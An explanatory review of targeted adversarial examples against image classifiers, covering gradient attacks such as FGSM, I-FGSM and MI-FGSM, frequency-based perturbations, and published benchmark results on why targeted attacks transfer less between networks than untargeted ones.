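# Targeted Adversarial Examples That Transfer Between Image Classifiers, and the Role of High and Low Image Frequencies

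## What are targeted adversarial examples, transfer and image frequencies?

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. For ImageNet, the photograph collection that most work on this subject uses, the list has 1,000 labels. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it returns the wrong label the attacker chose beforehand. For example, if the attacker wants a photograph of a beagle to be labeled "airliner", the label "basset" counts as a failure.

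Attackers often have no access to the classifier they want to fool, but they can alter a picture to fool another classifier whose workings they can inspect, then try it on the first. If the picture fools that one too, it transfers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that untargeted examples transfer easily between ImageNet classifiers, while targeted examples made with the methods of the time almost never got a second classifier to give the attacker's chosen label. Much later work tries to narrow that gap, and some of it uses image frequencies, where low frequencies are the broad, slowly changing areas of a picture and high frequencies are its fine detail.

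### Logits, softmax and loss

For each label on its list the network computes a raw score, the logit. A function named softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{m=1}^{K} e^{z_m}}$$

Suppose a classifier has three labels and gives a picture the logits 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the predicted label is "cat". Once one logit is far above the others, its probability is so close to one that raising the logit further barely changes it. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) describes this as a masking effect of softmax, because at limited decimal precision the computed probability stops changing even as the largest logit grows.

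The cross-entropy loss for a label $y$ is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives that label, $J(x, y) = -\log p_y$, so a less probable label has a higher loss. In the example the loss is 0.41 for "cat" and 2.41 for "truck". Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights to lower the loss on the correct labels. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture, using the gradient with respect to the pixel values, $\nabla_x J$. This gradient gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly.

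### The budget and the two objectives

Without a limit on the changes the task would be trivial, since the attacker could simply paste in a photograph of an airliner. The usual limit is a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the largest change that any single pixel value may undergo. In symbols, $\|x^* - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where $x$ is the original picture and $x^*$ the altered one. To enforce it, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, clip each value after every change:

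$$\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}(x') = \min\{255,\; x+\epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x-\epsilon,\; x'\}\}$$

With $\epsilon = 16$, a pixel value of 100 can end up anywhere from 84 to 116, and a value of 250 anywhere from 234 to 255. Kurakin and colleagues used values of $\epsilon$ of 16 or less because people see such changes as faint noise, if they see them at all, and because the attacks still often succeed. Sixteen has since become the usual value. Papers that rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1 write it as 16/255.

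The budget of 16 applies separately to each value in an image, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* how small changes add up in a linear model, which multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and sums the products. If the weights have average magnitude $m$ and every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by $\epsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though the change to each input stays the same size. Random noise of the same size shifts the total far less, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel.

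Both kinds of attack have this constraint, but they require different outputs from the classifier $f$. Here $y$ is the true label and $y^*$ is the label the attacker chooses.

| | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds if | $f(x^*) \neq y$ | $f(x^*) = y^*$, with $y^* \neq y$ |
| Works by | maximising $J(x^*, y)$ | minimising $J(x^*, y^*)$ |
| Subject to | $\|x^* - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$ | $\|x^* - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$ |

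An untargeted attack on an ImageNet classifier succeeds if it produces any of 999 wrong labels, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen label. Some wrong labels are also easier to produce than others. Kurakin and colleagues complained that an untargeted attack may only turn one breed of sled dog into another, so they also targeted the label that the network considered least likely for the image, which forces errors such as mistaking a dog for an airplane. The difficulty of a targeted attack therefore depends partly on how the experimenter picks the target.

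### Surrogate, victim and the model families

The classifier that the attacker can inspect is the surrogate model, and the unseen one is the victim model. An attack is white-box if the attacker has access to the model's weights and black-box otherwise. Some black-box attackers send the victim thousands of trial images and use its outputs to refine the attack. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) gives a figure of 10,000 to 100,000 queries per successful attack on ImageNet for this approach, before its own improvements. A transfer attack needs no queries. The usual measure of a targeted transfer attack is the targeted success rate, the share of adversarial images to which the victim gives the chosen label. Liu and colleagues called this the matching rate.

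Surrogates and victims mostly come from five model families. The first four below are convolutional networks, which slide small grids of learned weights across the picture and compute a weighted sum at each position.

- VGG networks are plain stacks of such layers, 16 or 19 deep in the common versions.
- ResNets add shortcuts that carry a block's input past the block and add it to the output, which makes networks of 50, 101 or 152 layers trainable.
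- DenseNets feed each layer the outputs of all earlier layers in its block.
- Inception networks run grids of several sizes side by side and join the results; GoogLeNet was the first of them.
- Vision transformers cut the picture into patches and use a mechanism known as attention to decide how strongly each patch should influence the others.

### Three gradient attacks

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

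$$x^* = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel value by the maximum allowed amount in one step, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Its derivation assumes that the loss is linear near the original image. For logistic regression, a linear two-label model, FGSM finds the worst change allowed. On handwritten 3s and 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the pixel range. In a deep network, the loss is only approximately linear, and the approximation can be poor over a step of 16 levels.

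Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps of size $\alpha$ and computed a fresh gradient at each. Their "basic iterative method" now usually goes by the name iterative FGSM, or I-FGSM:

$$x^*_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x^*_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^*_t, y))\}, \qquad x^*_0 = x$$

It recalculates the gradient at each step, moves the picture in the direction that increases the loss, and clips the total change whenever it exceeds the budget. With $\epsilon = 16$, they took 20 steps of one brightness level each. Later papers often set $\alpha = \epsilon/T$ for $T$ steps, so that the step sizes add up to the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a similar method used in much of the literature on defences, starts from a random point within the budget instead of from the original picture, as *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based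 Adaptive Matrix* (2025) explains.

More steps make the attack stronger on the surrogate and often weaker everywhere else. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, blame the greedy climb: I-FGSM runs into a nearby peak of the loss that is peculiar to the surrogate and stays there. Their remedy, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total $g$ of past gradients and steps in the direction of the total:

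$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x^*_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x^*_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x^*_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x^*_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\}$$

The running total, or momentum, steadies the direction from step to step and can carry the picture past small bumps in the loss. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how long old gradients count, and at $\mu = 0$ the method is the same as I-FGSM. Each gradient is divided by its total absolute size because gradients vary considerably in scale between steps, and a single large one would otherwise outweigh the rest.

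Untargeted images that Dong and colleagues made on Inception v3 show the effect. FGSM fooled Inception v3 72.3% of the time and Inception v4, which was not used to make the images, 28.2% of the time. I-FGSM reached 100% on Inception v3 but only 22.8% on Inception v4. MI-FGSM, which adds momentum, kept the 100% and reached 48.8% on Inception v4. I-FGSM also transferred worst in a much later benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, but MI-FGSM's lead over single-step FGSM was much smaller. From ResNet-50 to VGG-16, FGSM succeeded 54.6% of the time, I-FGSM 36.5% and MI-FGSM 57.9%. The benefit of momentum therefore depends on the pair of models.

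Each attack has a targeted version. The attacker replaces the true label $y$ with the target $y^*$ and steps down the loss instead of up, so that the last formula becomes

$$x^*_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x^*_t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\}$$

with $g$ now built from gradients of $J(x^*_t, y^*)$. Targeted attacks also tend to get more steps. The 2026 benchmark allows 10 for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones, both at 1.6 levels per step. Three hundred such steps in one direction would move a pixel by 480 levels, so in the targeted case the clipping does real work.

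### Waves in a picture

Frequency in an image is the rate at which brightness changes from place to place. A clear sky changes slowly and has low frequency; fur, gravel and camera noise change from one pixel to the next and have high frequency. The two-dimensional Fourier transform makes this exact. It describes a picture as a sum of striped wave patterns, each with its own spacing and direction, and reports how much of each pattern the picture holds. For a grey picture of $d$ by $d$ pixels:

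$$F(u,v) = \sum_{a=0}^{d-1}\sum_{b=0}^{d-1} x(a,b)\, e^{-2\pi i (ua+vb)/d}$$

The exponential is a compact way to write a cosine and a sine. $u$ and $v$ are the numbers of cycles the wave completes down and across the picture. They range from zero, which gives uniform brightness, to $d/2$, where light and dark alternate at every pixel. The magnitude of $F(u,v)$ is the wave's strength, and its phase (its angle as a complex number) determines where the stripes fall. An inverse formula recovers the picture exactly.

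The discrete cosine transform (DCT) does much the same with cosines alone, so its results are ordinary real numbers. The JPEG format relies on it. With the letters of the Fourier formula, the version that Guo and colleagues use is:

$$C(u,v) = s_u\, s_v \sum_{a=0}^{d-1}\sum_{b=0}^{d-1} x(a,b)\,\cos\frac{\pi u(2a+1)}{2d}\,\cos\frac{\pi v(2b+1)}{2d}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ run from 0 to $d-1$ and count half-cycles. The factors $s_u$ and $s_v$, equal to $\sqrt{1/d}$ at zero and $\sqrt{2/d}$ otherwise, keep the overall size of the numbers unchanged. Small values of $u$ and $v$ correspond to wide waves, so the low frequencies are in the top-left corner of the table $C$. Setting the rest of the table to zero and transforming back keeps only those frequencies. An attacker can filter a perturbation the same way to confine it to a chosen band of frequencies.

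### The Gaussian split

Blurring is a cruder way to the same end. A low-pass filter replaces each pixel by a weighted average of its surroundings, which leaves slow changes nearly intact and flattens fast ones. Wang, Shi and Wang (2023), in *LFAA*, the paper on an attack that adds a trained network's output to a blurred copy of the picture, use Gaussian weights, which fall off smoothly with the distance $(i,j)$ from the centre:

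$$W_{i,j} = \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\exp\left(-\frac{i^2+j^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Their grid of weights measures $4k+1$ pixels on each side, with $\sigma = k$; for $k = 4$ that is 17 by 17. (At that size the weights add up to about 0.93, so unless the software rescales them to one, the blurred copy comes out a little dark.) The blurred picture $W * x$ is the low-frequency component. Whatever the blur took away, $x - W*x$, is the high-frequency component, and the two add up to the original:

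$$x = W*x + (x - W*x)$$

For example, assume a row of five pixels has the values 100, 100, 140, 100 and 100, and continues at 100 on both sides. Blurring it with the weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 changes the centre to $25 + 70 + 25 = 120$ and each of its neighbours to $25 + 50 + 35 = 110$.

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original $x$ | 100 | 100 | 140 | 100 | 100 |
| Low-frequency part $W*x$ | 100 | 110 | 120 | 110 | 100 |
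| High-frequency part $x - W*x$ | 0 | −10 | +20 | −10 | 0 |

The even background goes entirely into the low part. Half the bright spot's height also goes there, as a soft bump, and the other half goes into the high part. Wang, Shi and Wang associate low frequencies with an object's shape and high frequencies with its texture. This is a fair rule of thumb, but it fails for outlines. Applying the same filter to the edge 100, 100, 100, 140, 140, 140 gives a high part of 0, 0, −10, +10, 0, 0, so the sharpness of the contour ends up in the part associated with texture.

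The result also depends on the width of the filter. Applying the three-weight filter to the first row twice, which amounts to one wider blur, lowers the centre to 115 and raises the outermost pixels to 102.5. The high-frequency part is now −2.5, −10, +25, −10, −2.5, so more of the same picture counts as high frequency. The sum $W*x + (x - W*x)$ gives back the original for any filter, so it provides no reason to choose one width over another.

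Each research group has therefore drawn its own border between low and high frequencies. Guo and colleagues got the best results from random noise when they kept the lowest eighth of the cosine waves in each direction, or 1/64 of the total. On a 224-pixel picture, those are stripes that repeat every 16 pixels or more. *GSBA$^K$* (2025), on an attack that queries its victim, keeps the lowest quarter in each direction, or 6.25% of the total, which includes stripes as little as 8 pixels apart. One setting in Sharma, Ding and Brubaker's *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) keeps 18.3%, which includes stripes less than 5 pixels apart. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), number their frequency bands from 0 to 63 and count 0 to 32 as low and the rest as high. A Gaussian filter has no sharp border. At $\sigma = 4$,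 stripes that repeat every 20 pixels lose about half their contrast, while wider stripes lose less and narrower ones lose more.

A pattern that repeats every 10 pixels is high-frequency by the one-eighth rule and almost entirely high-frequency under the Gaussian filter, but low-frequency in *GSBA$^K$* and in the 18.3% setting. Two papers can therefore report opposite findings about "low-frequency perturbations" and both be right, because they tested different bands. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) uses "high" and "low" frequency only relative to natural photographs, whose content is mostly low-frequency.

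## How much less do targeted attacks transfer than untargeted ones?

In the first large test on ImageNet, untargeted attacks fooled a second classifier about 80% of the time, while targeted attacks made it output the chosen label about 1.6% of the time. The gap is narrower in a benchmark from February 2026, and its size depends heavily on the attack and the classifier being attacked. The two success rates also measure different things, so part of the gap comes from how researchers measure success.

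### Five networks and 100 images

Liu and colleagues ran the first test in 2016 on ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They randomly chose 100 images that all five networks labelled correctly. For each image, they picked by hand a target label far in meaning from the true one, such as "sea lion" for a pug. They altered each image in 100 steps using Adam, an optimisation method that adapts its step sizes.

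The attacks had no firm limit on the change to any pixel, and the root mean square change was about 23 brightness levels. A limit of 16 levels per pixel would have kept this figure at or below 16, so the perturbations were larger than most later work allows.

The results for images made on ResNet-152 are typical. For untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues report the percentage of images that the victim still labels correctly, which was 19% for VGG-16. The untargeted success rates in the table are 100 minus this percentage.

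| Victim (surrogate: ResNet-152) | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 itself | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-101 | 87% | 2% |
| ResNet-50 | 82% | 1% |
| VGG-16 | 81% | 1% |
| GoogLeNet | 89% | 1% |

Across all 20 pairings of two different networks, untargeted success ranged from 61% to 95% and targeted success from 0% to 4%, with the averages of 80% and 1.6% given above. The targeted attack succeeded on every image against the surrogate itself, so the optimisation worked and only the transfer failed.

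Random guessing among 1,000 labels would hit the target 0.1% of the time. The targeted images did better, but they still hit it in only 31 of 2,000 trials (1.6%). Adding random noise to the images never produced a target label, and larger perturbations did not help. Even when Liu and colleagues counted a hit whenever the target was among the victim's five highest-scoring labels, the best rate was 10%.

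### Tests from 2017 to 2021

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that Google Brain organised for the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. Teams submitted attacks without knowing which classifiers they would face, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. The best untargeted attack scored 78.2% and the best targeted one 40.2%.

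The second figure, 40.2%, is far higher than 1.6% but is poor evidence of transfer. The same team won both tracks and saw no transfer in its targeted attacks, so it attacked several widely used public networks directly. Because the rules let contestants build on existing classifiers, much of the 40.2% probably came from defences that contained those networks. Every targeted attack in the contest also scored zero against at least one defence.

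Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, tested 18 ImageNet networks in all 306 pairings of surrogate and victim. Untargeted attacks again transferred much better, even though they counted a targeted attack as successful if the target was anywhere in the victim's top five predictions. Images made on the two VGG networks transferred well to most others, while images made on newer networks often fooled only networks in the same family.

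Katzir and Elovici (2021) found a much smaller gap in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* They trained 101 copies of a network that differed only in their random starting weights, used one as the surrogate and attacked the other 100. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, untargeted attacks transferred at an average rate of 8% and targeted attacks at 2%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the rates were 36% and 23%.

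However, Katzir and Elovici count a transfer as targeted whenever the victim gives the same wrong label as the surrogate, even if nobody chose that label beforehand. Both datasets have ten labels, so a victim whose wrong labels were random would match the surrogate one time in nine. The 23% therefore can't be used to estimate how often an attacker could make a victim give a chosen label when there are 1,000 labels.

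### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues compared more than a hundred attacks under common settings. They used 1,000 images with true and target labels, apparently the development set from the 2017 contest, and shrank them from 299 to 224 pixels a side. The perturbation budget was the usual 16. Targeted attacks ran for 300 steps and untargeted ones for 10. The surrogate was ResNet-50 unless they note otherwise, and the victims included three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences.

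The comparison below includes one targeted method, the Logit attack, and two untargeted ones, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM. The Logit attack is convenient to compare because it is simple. It raises the target label's logit directly instead of lowering the cross-entropy loss. ViT is a standard vision transformer.

| Attack, made on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
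| I-FGSM, untargeted | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM, untargeted | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| Logit, targeted | 57.2% | 22.8% | 19.4% | 2.4% |

On VGG-16 the Logit attack succeeds about two fifths as often as MI-FGSM, and on ViT about a sixth as often. On Inception v3 it succeeds slightly more often than I-FGSM, despite its harder goal. With 1,000 images, the sampling error on the 22.8% figure is about ±2.6 percentage points, so sampling error does not explain the differences on VGG-16.

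The Logit attack's 57.2% success rate on its own surrogate, in the first column, is oddly low. Liu and colleagues reached 100% on their surrogates, as do several other targeted attacks in the 2026 benchmark. The Logit attack's other figures may therefore understate what it can do.

Comparing targeted and untargeted results from different methods also mixes the difficulty of the goal with the quality of the method. Wang and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by running a few methods with both goals. One of them, BSR, shuffles and rotates blocks of the image while it computes gradients. Its attacks transfer from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 96.8% of the time when untargeted and 27.2% when targeted. For L2T, which searches for a good combination of image transformations at each step, the figures are 95.1% and 80.5%. The ratio between targeted and untargeted success therefore varies by method, and a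 method that excels at one may be mediocre at the other.

### What counts as an untargeted success

Classifiers make mistakes on ordinary photographs, and an untargeted test can credit those mistakes to the attacker. VGG-16 labels 71.5% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, according to the figures that Su and colleagues list. An "attack" that left every image untouched would therefore score 28.5% on it. Suppose a victim mislabels a share $e$ of the clean images, the attack fools it on a share $s$ of the rest, and the images it got wrong stay wrong. The measured rate is then

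$$e + (1-e)\,s$$

With $e = 0.285$ and $s = 0.10$, this comes to 35.7%, even though the attack fools the victim on only one in ten of the images it would otherwise classify correctly. Clean mistakes hardly affect a targeted test, because they count only if they happen to match the target.

Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by using only images that all five networks labelled correctly. However, fewer images qualify as the number of networks grows. In Su and colleagues' study, all 18 networks were correct on only 327 of 1,000 images. Those images are presumably easier to classify, so filtering removes one bias but may introduce another.

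The success formula in the 2026 benchmark counts every wrong label, including those on images the classifier gets wrong without an attack. This probably matters little for ordinary networks, because the contest's organisers labelled the images with a pretrained classifier and then checked the labels by hand. It seems to matter a lot for one of the defences, a classifier trained on adversarial images to resist them. I-FGSM scores 39.7% on it and MI-FGSM 40.6%, although the two are more than 20 points apart on VGG-16. The most likely reason is that this classifier mislabels many of the images even without an attack. The targeted Logit attack scores 0.1% on it, a figure that must count only the chosen label, whatever the printed formula implies. The difference between 40% and 0.1% therefore greatly overstates the gap between untargeted and targeted transfer.

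### Where the wrong labels land

Even when an untargeted attack really succeeds, it may cause only a small error. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) examines the labels given to 289,244 adversarial images that had fooled a second network. The images were made from 19,025 photographs that all seven networks in the study labelled correctly. The two attacks were PGD, with a large perturbation budget of 38/255, and Carlini-Wagner, which looks for a small perturbation that raises the target's logit above all others by a set margin.

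In 71% of the cases, the wrong label was already among the top five for the unaltered photograph. (The paper's results table gives 71.1%, but its count of 215,717 images works out at 74.6%.) The correct label ranked first, so for each photograph, four of the 999 possible wrong labels accounted for most of the errors. Both attacks had pushed the surrogate towards a selected label, so many of these images were failed targeted attacks that are usually counted as untargeted successes.

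Ozbulak and colleagues then grouped the labels by meaning, using the hierarchy ImageNet is built on. The last column below shows the share of wrong labels that would fall in the same group as the original label if they were chosen at random.

| True label belongs to | Labels in the group | Errors that stay in the group | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and other canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
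| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Cats and other felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Hoofed mammals | 17 | 44.3% | 1.6% |

More errors stay within a large group because it contains more wrong labels, but the results for felines and hoofed mammals show that size is not the main cause. How much an error within a group matters depends on what the classifier is used for.

If 71% of the untargeted successes in the 2016 test had also gone to labels in the victim's original top five, excluding those near misses would reduce the 80% untargeted success rate to roughly 23%. That is still more than ten times the targeted rate, so near misses can account for a good part of the gap, but not all of it.

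### Choosing the target

Because errors favour nearby labels, a targeted attack is far easier when the target is the victim's second guess than when it is the last. Liu and colleagues chose distant labels by hand. Su and colleagues used both random targets and the label that the network considered least likely. In 96.6% of cases, the shortest path in the hierarchy between the least likely label and the true one was longer than five links, their threshold for calling two labels unrelated.

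Random targets fall in between, and their difficulty depends on the image. A random target is another canine about 13% of the time for a photograph of a dog, but another feline about 1% of the time for a photograph of a cat. An average over many images hides this difference, and the tests in two papers that use random targets may not be equally hard if the papers use different sets of photographs.

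### Steps, weights and file formats

The number of steps affects targeted and untargeted attacks differently. Su and colleagues found that untargeted I-FGSM images usually transferred better after fewer steps. A single step is nearly useless for a targeted attack. With FGSM, even the network used to make the images assigned them the target label less than 3% of the time. Comparing the two kinds of attack at the same number of steps would therefore put one at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues follow the usual practice of giving targeted attacks more steps, and their targeted attacks use thirty times as many gradient computations as their untargeted ones. In the 2017 contest, which allowed 500 seconds for each batch of 100 images, the winning targeted attack used only 20 or 40 steps.

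Two papers that report attacks on "ResNet-50" may also have used different classifiers, because the torchvision software library, a common source of pretrained networks, has replaced its older ResNet weights with ones trained on more heavily altered images. Wang and colleagues consider the new weights more robust and recommend them, but do not measure how much the new weights change the success rates.

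On CIFAR-10, Katzir and Elovici made two versions of each adversarial image, using surrogates that differed only in their random starting weights. Excluding cases where neither version fooled any victim, the two versions had the same targeted outcome only 14% of the time. The average success rate may well be stable across retrained surrogates, but it is a poor predictor of whether any one image will transfer.

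How an image is saved and resized before the test can also affect transfer. Attack programs compute pixel values as decimals, while an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. Some researchers test the decimal version, which an attacker could not upload as a normal picture, so Wang and colleagues recommend saving the image as a PNG or JPG first. Rounding moves each value by at most half a level, or about 3% of a budget of 16, so its effect at that budget is probably small. Rounding matters more for attacks that seek the smallest possible perturbation, and Kurakin and colleagues note that these can fail after rounding alone. JPG compression changes the picture further and can take it outside the budget. Su and colleagues saw transfer fall significantly when they resized images to fit a victim, so they cropped them or added a white border instead.

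The attacker has one more advantage in all of these ImageNet tests, because the surrogate and victim were trained on the same photographs with the same 1,000 labels. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* calls this a significant assumption. A victim model in the real world may have been trained on different images, and its labels may not include the target class.

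## Why do targeted attacks transfer less?

Ordinary classifiers seem to have enough in common for untargeted attacks to transfer, but too little for most targeted ones. A targeted attack often works on the surrogate by changing patterns that matter a lot to that network but very little to the victim. The evidence for this is fairly good, although most of it comes from ResNet surrogates. Weak optimisation also explains some of the gap, and a perturbation may contain too little that resembles the target class.

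### One label instead of 999

Every possible picture is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, and a classifier divides this space into regions, one for each label. An untargeted attack only has to move the picture out of the region of its true label, while a targeted attack has to move it into one particular region. If the victim's regions lie in slightly different places from the surrogate's, a picture that is well outside the true region for the surrogate will probably be outside it for the victim too, but it can easily miss the victim's target region if that region is small.

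However, the number of labels can't be the whole explanation, because two classifiers often agree on a wrong label that nobody chose. Liu and colleagues made untargeted adversarial images on VGG-16. When an image fooled both networks in a pair, the two gave the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases. For VGG-16 paired with each of the other four networks, that amounts to 15 to 19 of the 100 images. When the attackers chose a distant target by hand, the same four networks gave that label for only one or two images in 100, about a tenth as many.

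Some of this agreement came from labels that classifiers seem to give to altered pictures in general. VGG-16 labeled 15% of the images "jigsaw puzzle", compared with 8% to 12% for the three ResNets and 7% for GoogLeNet. An attacker would presumably have found "jigsaw puzzle" an easier target than "sea lion".

Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, varied how specific the target was. They mainly study speech recognition, where a target is a whole sentence, and they estimate that there are about $10^{26}$ possible sequences of five English words. They suspected that such specificity is enough to make targeted attacks transfer badly, and tested this on CIFAR-10, which has only ten labels.

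They made adversarial images on a ResNet-18 and tested them on a ResNet-50. Instead of choosing only the top label, the attack chose the top $k$ labels in order. With $k = 3$, for example, a picture of an airplane might have to come out as "car" first, "bird" second and "frog" third. The attack drew the labels and their probabilities at random, then altered the picture to bring the surrogate's probabilities close to them. The score is the share of the $k$ places that the victim gets right:

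$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{victim's } i\text{th label} = \text{target's } i\text{th label}\right]$$

The bracket is 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise. A random ranking gets each place right one time in ten, so its expected score is 10% for every $k$. The score stayed above 95% on the surrogate throughout. On the victim, it was above 30% at $k = 1$ and fell towards 10% as $k$ grew.

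This fits the narrow-goal argument, but the experiment has weaknesses. At large $k$, many of the target probabilities are nearly equal. With all ten labels, the average gap between the fifth and sixth probabilities is only 0.02, so a slight difference between the two networks can swap them. The recipe also doesn't exclude the true label as a target, which may have inflated the result at $k = 1$. The main weakness is that the experiment starts from an ordinary targeted attack and makes it more specific, so it doesn't test the step from untargeted to targeted, where the difference in transfer occurs.

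Olivier and colleagues also tested a much less specific target than usual, this time in speech recognition. They trained five small speech recognisers that differed only in their random seeds, and altered recordings so that the transcript would begin with the extra word "But". The attack transferred in 18% of cases on average, and in 11% to 28% of cases for individual pairs of recognisers. Earlier work had found 0% transfer for whole-sentence targets, but it used an older type of recogniser, so the two experiments differed in more than the specificity of the target.

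### Perpendicular gradients, matching boundaries

Liu and colleagues also examined where the regions of their five ImageNet networks lie. They began with the gradients, which they compared by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|_2\,\|g_2\|_2}$$

A cosine of 1 means two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The averages for the ten pairs of networks ranged from 0.01 to 0.04, so the change that most increases one network's loss is almost perpendicular to the change that most increases another's. This contradicts an earlier explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues, who worked with small datasets and thought that perturbations transfer because they line up with the weights of different models.

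The cosines are small but not quite zero. For comparison, two random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003. Gradients with a small cosine can also have a larger part in common. If two gradients share a component one fifth as long as each gradient, and the rest of each is perpendicular, their cosine is $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$.

Next, Liu and colleagues plotted the labels that each network gives to images on a plane passing through a photograph of an anemone fish. One axis was VGG-16's gradient and the other was a random direction perpendicular to it. In all five networks, the correct label covered a small area around the photograph, and the edges of these areas nearly coincided.

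Two classifiers can have perpendicular gradients and matching boundaries because a gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of a picture, while the boundary lies some way off. Suppose classifiers A and B each give the correct label inside a circle of radius 10, and their loss grows with distance from the circle's centre. A's centre is 0.1 to the right of the picture and B's is 0.1 above it. At the picture, A's loss rises fastest to the left and B's rises fastest downwards, so the gradients are perpendicular. Yet the two circles almost coincide, and moving the picture 10.1 to the left takes it outside both.

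The plots suggest that real gradients are just as local. A step against VGG-16's gradient should make the correct label more probable, and for a short distance it does. But an image moved further in that direction leaves the correct region sooner than one moved in a random direction.

The networks agree much less beyond the boundary. Along VGG-16's gradient, the first wrong label for all three ResNets was "orange", but further from the photograph even the ResNets gave different labels from one another. Each slice contained only 9 to 21 of the 1,000 labels. Single-step attacks search along one line in such a slice, so they will seldom reach their target label, which helps explain why they usually miss it even on the surrogate.

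To see where a target region lies, Liu and colleagues made a targeted image on four networks at once, leaving out ResNet-101, and plotted a slice through it. The four networks' target regions overlapped closely, as expected, because the attack had optimised the image for all four. ResNet-101's target region had nearly the same centre but was much smaller. ResNet-101 gave the target label to 43% of the 100 images made this way, compared with 1% or 2% of images made on a single network. However, the changes were also larger, with a root mean square of about 31 brightness levels instead of 23. The victim therefore often has a target region that an attack can reach, but a single surrogate predicts its position poorly.

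Very small perturbations also transfer poorly. In the slice for VGG-16, the correct region contained a small hole that the other networks lacked, so an image in that hole fools only VGG-16. This matches a result from Liu and colleagues, who made untargeted images with a root mean square change of only 1.2 to 1.6 levels. The images always fooled the network they were made for, but fooled the others at most 16% of the time.

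These plots show the pattern for one photograph and a few slices of a very large space, so we can't tell from them how common it is. They also don't show why networks trained on the same photographs assign the same label to different regions of that space.

### Features that two classifiers may not share

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer an account of what a perturbation actually changes. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. For a classifier with two labels, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

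$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robust if this remains true after the worst perturbation $\delta$ that the rules allow:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second test. For example, suppose a feature is 1 for every dog and −1 for every cat. If the largest allowed perturbation can shift it by 0.3, its worst-case value for a dog is 0.7, so the feature is robust. If the perturbation can shift it by 2, an attacker can change a dog's value to −1, so the feature is non-robust. Ordinary training uses both kinds because both help lower the loss.

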